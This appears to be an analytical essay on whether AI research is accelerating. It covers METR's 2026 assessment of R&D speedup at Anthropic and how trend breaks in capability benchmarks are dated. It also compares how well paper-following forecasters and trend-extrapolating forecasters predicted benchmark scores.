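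In its share-listing filing in early November, Anthropic stated more bluntly that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet the threshold, overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

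### METR's measurement at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the team examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staff surveys and data on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

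The main public evidence is a fit to Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The fit includes unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training finished in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Earlier public estimates of the speedup were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 in September and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.) In this case the system cards provided some notice, because they included a rate of progress as well as a score.

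Published scores had shown much of this by June, without any paper, leak or inside access. In Epoch AI's table, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. These slopes use only the end points, and the uncertainty in the last score alone would allow a ratio from 1.4 to 2.1.

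In the same table, Anthropic's best model in September 2025 was 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, so part of its later gain was catching up. Measured from GPT-5's score, the rise to June 2026 is about 18 points a year, only 1.3 times Epoch's long-run rate. METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it adds other laboratories' models. METR says this lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was trailing in 2025, but too low if other companies' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks. The frontier score is the best public result from any laboratory, so an acceleration at one company is at most a leading indicator of a break in that score's trend.

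METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the twofold speedup in October, which on a multiplicative scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model. The pace of progress only doubled, which suggests that the staff estimates are inflated or that most of the extra work does little to improve the models. METR found the estimates hard to interpret.

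The main dispute about METR's result is whether it shows a jump in level or a change in slope, which can look the same for a while. Globaia reports both readings. If the speedup was a single step and the new pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to five years. Writers at the newsletter Scheme note that a one-time jump, perhaps from one larger training run, fits the data as well as a feedback loop does. METR's finding on compute weakens that explanation, but the evidence that might settle it was redacted. METR could say when redactions affected its conclusions, and it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

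Its companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. So the acceleration was perhaps four months old by the time outsiders could read a careful estimate of it. The pace still surprised people who follow the field closely. In August, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of a pace this fast below 4%.

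### Newer jumps in November 2026

Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The largest gain was on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stayed ahead on a test of business workflows.

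The RoboDojo result is the best candidate for a new trend break, but it is a single score on one test. The newspaper reports that the model's robot skills improved even on tasks it was not explicitly trained on. If so, a forecaster who followed robotics papers would have been following the wrong research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also credits the models with designing three working electronic devices and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A new training method, more data or general progress could each explain these results.

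The combined index also moved. Globaia puts the ECI frontier at 174 with Fable 5.2. A line fitted to Epoch's record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 reaches about 168 by that date, so the new score is about 6 points above trend, or five months early. However, Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models, which can change old scores. GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's version and 126 in the earlier table. A shift of that size could account for much of the 6-point gap, and only later models will show whether the gap lasts.

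Later in November OpenAI published a measure that could give earlier warning, the perplexity of its base models over time. It urged other laboratories to do the same and proposed the figure as a way to pace development, as thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

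A model that assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of 2.8, and a better model has a lower one. Laboratories train the base model before they fine-tune it, so a sharp fall in perplexity could precede a rise in benchmark scores by months if companies published the figure promptly. Perplexity would not have signalled the 2024 break, though. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained more than 50 points on AIME through reinforcement learning, starting from a base model whose perplexity was already fixed.

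## How long publication led the scores, and how often promising papers led nowhere

Lead time runs from the date of a paper's first version, which is easy to find, to the date of the trend break, which is harder to determine. Estimates of when the 2024 break happened range from April to October, so a paper from that summer came before the break on some estimates and after it on others.

### When the 2024 break happened

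Epoch AI took the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a hinge:

ECI = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − τ)

Here *t* is the date and τ is the date of the hinge. The slope is *b* before the hinge and *b* + *c* after it. The team tried 5,000 values of τ and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. Scores rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. For METR's time-horizon data, the same method gave a hinge in October 2024 and a smaller speed-up of 40%.

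The evidence for a break is stronger than the evidence for its date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used criteria that penalise extra parameters, and one of them favoured two lines by 5.7 to 1. But the estimated date of the break varied widely when Epoch AI refitted the lines to random resamples of the data. Its 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which ends before o1 came out on 12 September 2024.

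*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, also found a hinge in April 2024. Its detector reports an acceleration only when the slope more than doubles, so it would not have reported this 1.95-fold rise. In simulations with moderate noise, the detector caught a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1/0.38).

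An April date is hard to explain because the first reasoning model came out five months later. One possible reason is that the hinge formula does not allow a jump. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and ordinary models. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the ordinary line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises about 14.2 points a year and the ordinary line about 6.4, a difference of 7.8, so the lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A formula that makes the lines meet will therefore tend to date the break months before the release of the models that caused the jump.

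The test on held-out data that Epoch AI published in April 2026 supports this explanation. The pair of separate lines, which allows a jump, did best on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI also tried five curves that bend upwards smoothly, including a quadratic and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Several of these did nearly as well when it dropped observations and reran the comparison, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish its exact shape.

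WeirdML, the one measure that did not accelerate, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks of this kind. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The 2024 break may therefore have occurred mainly on the kinds of tasks laboratories trained for.

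Ordinary models are the main evidence for an earlier date. In Epoch AI's table, the best ordinary model scored 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) and 137.6 in February 2025 (GPT-4.5). The record rose by 0.3 points in about a year and then by 11.1 points in the next. On METR's measure, an ordinary model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. Both comparisons are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score is about nine points wide, so the flat year may be partly measurement error, and the ranges for the two time horizons overlap heavily.

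Models that write out long reasoning are also hard to separate from ordinary ones. According to Epoch AI, developers released the first of these models within the same few months as they began using more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Some of the ordinary models may have benefited from the added reinforcement learning.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a rival account, with one S-shaped curve for base models and another for reasoning. It puts the inflection point for base models, where growth is fastest and starts to slow, at 21 November 2024, and it attributes most of the improvement of the past two years to reasoning. Its curves fit better than METR's exponential, but they have more parameters, so the comparison is not rigorous. The paper also projected that capabilities would plateau soon. The ECI had not plateaued by June 2026, when Claude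 Fable 5 scored half a point above the reasoning line.

September 2024 is therefore the best date for the break that reasoning models caused. April 2024 is a serious alternative, particularly if progress in ordinary models had already sped up.

### Lead times

The lead times below run from the month a paper's first version appeared to the month of the break. A method qualifies if a published recipe for the record-setting system includes it. OpenAI has not published o1's recipe, so DeepSeek-R1's stands in. The first table covers the 2022 break on MATH and the first jump on SWE-bench.

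| Method | First published | Record | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on mathematics | March 2021 | Minerva, June 2022 | 15 |
| Scratchpads | December 2021 | Minerva, June 2022 | 6 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | Minerva, June 2022 | 5 |
| Majority voting | March 2022 | Minerva, June 2022 | 3 |
| Alternating reasoning and action (ReAct) | October 2022 | SWE-agent, April 2024 | 18 |

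The next table gives lead times for the 2024 break under three end dates: Epoch's hinge in the ECI, the announcement of o1, and the hinge in METR's data. It includes two studies that measured the value of test-time compute but gave no recipe, because a forecaster could still have used them. A negative number means the paper came after the break.

| Published work | First published | To April 2024 | To September 2024 | To October 2024 |
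|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on final answers | October 2021 | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | 27 | 32 | 33 |
| Self-taught reasoning | March 2022 | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| Survey of training and test-time compute (Villalobos and Atkinson) | July 2023 | 9 | 14 | 15 |
| GRPO | February 2024 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Test-time compute on MATH (Snell and colleagues) | August 2024 | −4 | 1 | 2 |

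The choice of date matters little for old papers. Self-taught reasoning leads by about two years or more in every column. The paper by Snell and colleagues came out about five weeks before o1 but four months after the April hinge, so it was either a very short warning or none. Using the ends of Epoch's 90% interval widens the range further, to between 12 and 29 months for self-taught reasoning and between −11 and 6 months for GRPO.

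The date of the trend break also affects which papers qualify. If the break came in April 2024, ordinary models produced it, and nobody has shown that self-taught reasoning or GRPO contributed to those models. The April column would then measure only elapsed time, and the real lead time would be that of some other method the laboratories have not described.

A long lead can also exaggerate how much warning a reader had. Zelikman and colleagues published self-taught reasoning 30 months before o1, when it scored 10.7% on GSM8K. The first strong evidence that the method worked in mathematics came eight months later, 22 months before o1, from DeepMind's results with a 70-billion-parameter model. The first public evidence that reinforcement learning on checked answers could add 50 points on AIME came in January 2025, four months after o1, when DeepSeek published R1.

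### What sets the length of the lead

The four methods behind Minerva led its scores by 3 to 15 months. The three with the shortest leads change only the prompt or the number of attempts, so Google could apply them to a model it had already trained. Reinforcement learning needs a new training run and a strong enough model to start from. DeepSeek's early attempts failed with models larger than the one Zelikman and colleagues had used in 2022, so the method may have had to wait for better base models. That would explain why it led by 30 months and voting by three.

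Researchers can publish a small experiment early because it needs little compute, but a record score needs a large training run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, though checking an innovation at scale often takes much more compute than the original experiments. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than hardware became cheaper. If that continues, small laboratories will be able to test fewer of the ideas that matter, and fewer early papers based on small experiments may appear.

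Engineering can add months even when a strong model is available. GPT-4 Turbo went on sale in November 2023, 13 months after ReAct was published, but a team did not release the tools that made ReAct's loop work on SWE-bench until April 2024. SWE-bench was released in October 2023, a year after ReAct, so ReAct could not have caused a break in the benchmark's scores before then.

Companies also choose when to release a model. Reuters reported on Q\*, the forerunner of OpenAI's Strawberry project, ten months before o1. If its reports were right, OpenAI already had a result for at least part of the 30-month lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time OpenAI spent improving the system and how much it spent deciding to sell it. A handful of cases is too little evidence to estimate how many months each of the four influences adds.

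### How old the ingredients of large models are

Barnett lists publication dates for innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. The table uses those dates to show how old each innovation was when the model's technical report came out, in July 2024 for Llama 3 and December 2024 for DeepSeek-V3.

| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations in the list | 24 | 17 |
| Median age | About 40 months | About 28 months |
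| Less than a year old | 4 | 6 |

Five innovations appear in both columns. The medians are close to the 30 months between self-taught reasoning and o1, but they measure the innovations' ages, which are probably longer than the true adoption times. For example, byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens, dates from 2015 and had been standard for years, so its age is a poor measure of how quickly Meta adopted it.

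Of the six innovations in DeepSeek-V3 that were less than a year old, five came from DeepSeek itself. The sixth was a method for training a model to predict several tokens at once. The 12 innovations from elsewhere, including that one, had a median age of about 39 months. Some of this difference arises because, as Barnett points out, developers are more likely to cite their own work. But a company can also put its own idea into a model within months, and it may publish the idea only when it releases the model. DeepSeek's own version of multi-token prediction has the same date as its report on V3, so it gave no advance notice.

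Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, counted how often the ten largest documented language models used each innovation, up to June 2023. Google's innovations, excluding DeepMind's, were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's were adopted about a third as often. This suggests a forecaster should give more weight to a method if its inventors work at a company that trains very large models. They didn't measure how long adoption took, and they drew their list of innovations from a survey of large language models, which was more likely to cover methods that had already caught on.

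Neither study can show how often a promising paper fails, because each begins with methods that somebody used or that a survey described. Barnett included only innovations in the finished models, so his list would be the same however many failures researchers had published.

### Why timing alone finds no false alarms

The currency-crisis researchers counted a warning as good if a crisis followed within 24 months. That rule doesn't work for AI papers because it would count almost any paper published between mid-2020 and September 2024 as a good warning, whether it was about reasoning or image compression. Papers from the two years before 30 June 2022 preceded Minerva's record, and papers from the two years before 12 September 2024 preceded o1. Only papers from the roughly ten weeks between those periods, in the summer of 2022, could be false alarms.

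A useful rule must depend on whether the method contributed to the break. This is hard to judge, and for closed models it must be inferred. The rule also needs a list of promising methods drawn up by someone who did not know the outcome.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang and colleagues, 2021) tested one such group, modifications to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all language models. The researchers wanted to know why so few of the many published modifications had come into wide use. They implemented more than 40 in one codebase and trained them with one recipe, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most of the gains disappeared or were no larger than the differences between runs that varied only in random starting values. The researchers suggested that a modification might help only in the narrow setting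 its inventors had tried, or might depend on details of their code.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 modifications published after 2021 and larger models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. If none of the modifications works and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the pass threshold by the number of comparisons. After this correction, two modifications still improved the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but one of them made training collapse at 3 billion parameters in all three runs. By this standard, 18 of the 20 were false alarms, or 19 counting the one that collapsed.

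The later study scored models on tasks as well as perplexity, because earlier work had found that perplexity does not reliably predict task accuracy when models differ in design and size. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a public measure of progress. A fall in perplexity across one company's models might still be informative if their design stayed much the same.

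These results are only indirect evidence about trend breaks. A modification that improves a small model by 1% is useful but would never raise a frontier score much, and one that fails at 3 billion parameters might work at 300 billion. But the results do show that we can learn little from a published gain when nobody has repeated the experiment under the same conditions as competing modifications.

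### Retests of reasoning methods

Reasoning methods are also harder to compare with a baseline, because many call the model several times and so use more compute. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. If three copies answer and then revise twice, they produce nine responses, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine independent answers.

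In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues compared debate between copies of a model with voting on independent answers. Debate did slightly better than voting when both used the same number of copies, but significantly worse when both used the same number of responses. They concluded that debate works mainly by reaching agreement among several answers, which voting does with less computation.

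*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) extended the idea to seven strategies and five models, including GPT-4. The researchers capped each strategy at 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens, counting both input and output. Voting among independent chains of thought beat the other strategies on all five sets of problems, with a much smaller budget. The researchers then divided the budget of tree of thoughts, which searches through partial solutions, into tokens used to write steps and tokens used to judge them. Judging could be a good use of compute, but the models were bad at it.

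Two papers from 2026 reached similar results. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, debate beat voting only slightly on average, because it spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed. *Sample More, Reflect Less* tested Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own work, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

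*Sample More, Reflect Less* also cites a theoretical explanation for debate's poor showing. Let *bₜ* be the copies' belief in the right answer after round *t*. If all the copies update at once, the belief forms a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value:

E[*bₜ*₊₁ | *bₜ*] = *bₜ*

A belief that is 60% before a round may rise on one question and fall on another, but its expected value after the round is still 60%. This kind of debate therefore has no expected gain over a majority vote. The argument does not apply to debates that add new information, such as the output of a program that checks an answer.

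### A tally

No published study has counted how many reasoning methods from before the 2024 break later contributed to a break, so the tally below is an original count, and another reader could score some rows differently. It covers seven strategies that researchers retested in June 2024. All seven had appeared by May 2023, and the researchers chose them before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. Epoch's April hinge was two months earlier, but nobody had reported it yet. Under the strict verdict, a strategy counts only if a published recipe for a record-setting system used it as its inventors described it. Under the loose verdict, a strategy also counts if its central idea came back in another form.

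| Strategy | What became of it | Strict verdict | Loose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Added about 17 points to Minerva's MATH score | Contributed | Contributed |
| Least-to-most prompting, which solves easier sub-problems first | Lost to voting; no part in R1's recipe | False alarm | False alarm |
| Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan before solving | Lost to voting; no part in R1's recipe | False alarm | False alarm |
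| Progressive-hint prompting, which feeds earlier answers back as hints | Lost to voting; no part in R1's recipe | False alarm | False alarm |
| Reflexion, which keeps a memory of past failures | Lost to voting; R1-Zero learned to revisit its steps through training | False alarm | Contributed |
| Multi-agent debate | Most of its gain came from voting | False alarm | False alarm |
| Tree of thoughts | Lost to voting; DeepSeek dropped a related search; o3 may have used search | False alarm | Unclear |

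On the strict verdict, six of the seven strategies (86%) were false alarms. On the loose verdict, four or five were. The sample is small, so if each strategy were an independent draw, a 95% interval for the strict rate would run from about 42% to nearly 100%. The strategies are not really independent, though, because most share the weakness of relying on an untrained model to judge or organise its own work.

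The verdict in Reflexion's row depends heavily on what a forecaster was supposed to learn from the paper. A forecaster who expected a memory of failures in the prompt to raise frontier scores would have been wrong. Models did gain a lot from checking and revising their own work, but only because developers trained them to do it, and the retests would have been evidence against predicting that gain.

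The list also leaves out training methods, so it probably overstates the failure rate of reasoning research as a whole. Of the six published methods compared with R1's recipe earlier, the recipe used three and included one as an option, and DeepSeek rejected the other two. But those six were chosen because later events made them interesting. The next table compares the four lists.

| List | Chosen | Methods | Held up | False alarms |
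|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer modifications since 2021 | For a retest | 20 | 1 or 2 | 90–95% |
| Reasoning strategies | For a retest, before o1 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Methods compared with R1 | After R1 | 6 | 3 or 4 | 33–50% |
| Innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | Because the models used them | 36 | 36 | 0% |

The standards for holding up differ, since a modification had to beat a baseline and a reasoning strategy had to help set a record. Even so, the false-alarm rate is lower for lists whose compilers knew more about the outcome. Only the lists drawn up for retests resemble what a forecaster faces, and even those favour well-known methods, because papers that everyone ignored don't get retested. If a typical promising paper has roughly a one-in-seven chance of contributing to a break, a reader needs other evidence to tell which ones will.

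A forecaster who kept only methods that beat a simple baseline could have dropped debate, but would also have discarded self-taught reasoning, whose paper was among those that mattered most. Huang and colleagues published an equal-compute retest of debate five months after the main paper on it, which could have justified dropping the method almost a year before o1. In 2022, self-taught reasoning scored about half as much on GSM8K as ordinary training on human solutions with a model of the same size.

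## Forecasters who followed research compared with forecasters who extended trends

None of the main forecasting contests on AI benchmarks directly compared the two approaches. A direct test would ask two groups the same questions on the same day, show one group only the past scores and the other the papers as well, and compare the accuracy of their forecasts. So the evidence is indirect, and comes from contests whose groups probably differed in how much research they read, from the reasons forecasters gave, and from forecasters who later graded their own predictions.

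### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in the subjects in question and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on other questions. Around July, they forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They then tried to persuade participants who disagreed with them, and forecast again around October.

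The experts had more reason to read AI papers, while superforecasters tend to start elsewhere. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster describes carefully reading the exact wording of a question, for which the Institute had supplied a historical baseline. But the two groups only roughly represent the two approaches, since experts can also extend trends and superforecasters can also read papers.

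The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the eventual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
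| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would show that the experts had put about 65 times as much probability on the full set. But progress in language models drove all four, so the experts' four correct forecasts are closer to one success than to four. The results surprised the experts too, who had given an Olympiad gold by 2025 less than a 10% chance.

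The superforecasters' worst miss came in the first round, when their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. OpenAI reached 69.6% in May 2023. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt attributed the miss to their failure to predict Minerva, which reached 50.3% at about the time the first forecasts were due. Some of them may have run out of time, and the experts may have done better simply because they knew about the Minerva paper. That would be an advantage of following research, but a narrow one, because readers of the paper learned the current score, which someone extending a trend also needs.

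The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round, and at least one participant cited the failure of the 2021 contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The final forecasts were for 2024, so in 2023 Steinhardt compared them with the latest Metaculus forecast instead of results. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would beat the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would beat the experts'. For MMLU the chances were 50% and 30%. Results should beat a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile only about 5% of the time, so both groups looked too confident, the superforecasters more so.

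Across all 38 resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants (0.18 standard deviations), but even the medians did not beat the trend rule.

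This is the best evidence in favour of extending trends, but most of the 38 questions had little to do with benchmarks and covered topics such as bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Institute explained that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A benchmark score in the middle of its range can change faster. A no-change forecast for MATH in July 2022 would have been 19 points too low a year later, and a line through its two record scores was 15 points too high.

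The climate questions are relevant to why the experts did better on AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so than the other group.

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

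Climate experts presumably follow climate research as closely as AI experts follow AI research. If following research had made the AI experts more accurate, it should have helped the climate experts too. A simpler explanation that fits both results is that experts expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

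The discussion between rounds did not always help, and on the cost of training runs the experts abandoned a better forecast after it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and Piper expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who went through the tournament's results added that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs a little.

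### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents already followed the field. Epoch AI analysed the results and found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of human experts. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

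| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. The OSWorld comparison is loose because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Between 127 and 149 people gave a usable 80% interval for each benchmark. Their uncertainty was about right, since 81% of the intervals across all five benchmarks contained the result. For the annualised revenue of AI companies, only 58% of intervals contained the result.

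Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some who forecast low scores on Cybench had not extended the existing trend. They wrote that the tasks were hard, without saying how that led to a number. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. Respondents also started from a score that was too low. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%, 10 points above the score they showed respondents. A correct starting score might have removed half of the error.

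Respondents who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified reasoned from how models improve. Some thought that coding was especially well suited to reasoning models, and some thought that laboratories were tuning their models to this test. Others argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep middle part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thought all these arguments were broadly right and found the shortfall slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's audit of February 2026 suggests that models could not honestly score much above 84%. If so, these respondents understood how models were improving but overlooked the faults in the test.

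RE-Bench is the only benchmark where forecasters' reasons matched the two approaches. Those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to cite reasoning models and the tasks' fast feedback. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave thin reasons, such as calling their answer a naive guess. Those in between relied more on past rates of improvement, and the result of 1.13 fell in their range. This is only slight evidence for extending trends, because few people gave reasons and those who used past rates disagreed about the rate. The result also covers only five of the seven tasks and leaves out some of the best models of late 2025.

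OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The earlier group's median was about 30 points below the eventual score of 40.7%, and the later group's was about 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% was close to the eventual score because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions.

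Forecasters who answered before o3 had had almost three months to consider o1, whose gains were largest on questions with short, checkable answers, like those in FrontierMath. They still expected a FrontierMath score of only about 10% after another year. o3's reported score of 24% then raised the median forecast by about 40 points, which was too much. Part of the overshoot came from the 24% itself, which OpenAI had measured. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the forecasting question, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

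The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had made the same mistake. In May 2025 the analyst expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle most graduate-level problems should score about 75%. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether a model can solve it, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The analyst also admitted to having given o3 too much weight.

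### Forecasters who graded themselves

Cotra entered the same survey on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and finished third despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to her own review in Planned Obsolescence. She underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion.

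In January 2026 she made new forecasts, this time mainly by extending trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169 for the end of 2026. By November Globaia put it at 174, although refitting the index can shift its scores by several points.

Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon failed much sooner. When she made it, the longest horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. At the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that a horizon of only 24 hours in December was no longer very plausible, and her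 new guess was over 100 hours.

Her choice of trend line mattered more here than anything she could have read about methods. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. Extending that pace for a year from 4.8 hours gives about 50 hours, twice her forecast. The leading models of late 2025 also surprised the Redwood researcher by exceeding expectations, and Opus 4.6 did so again after the researcher had raised them.

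Cotra had also made ten forecasts about concrete tasks, five that she thought about 80% likely by the end of 2026 and five about 20% likely. She scored them in August with help from two AI models. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counted two of the five likelier tasks as done, because models had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Of the five less likely tasks, she thought only writing a publishable mathematics paper had arguably been done, and critics doubted that an AI could explain its proof well enough. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

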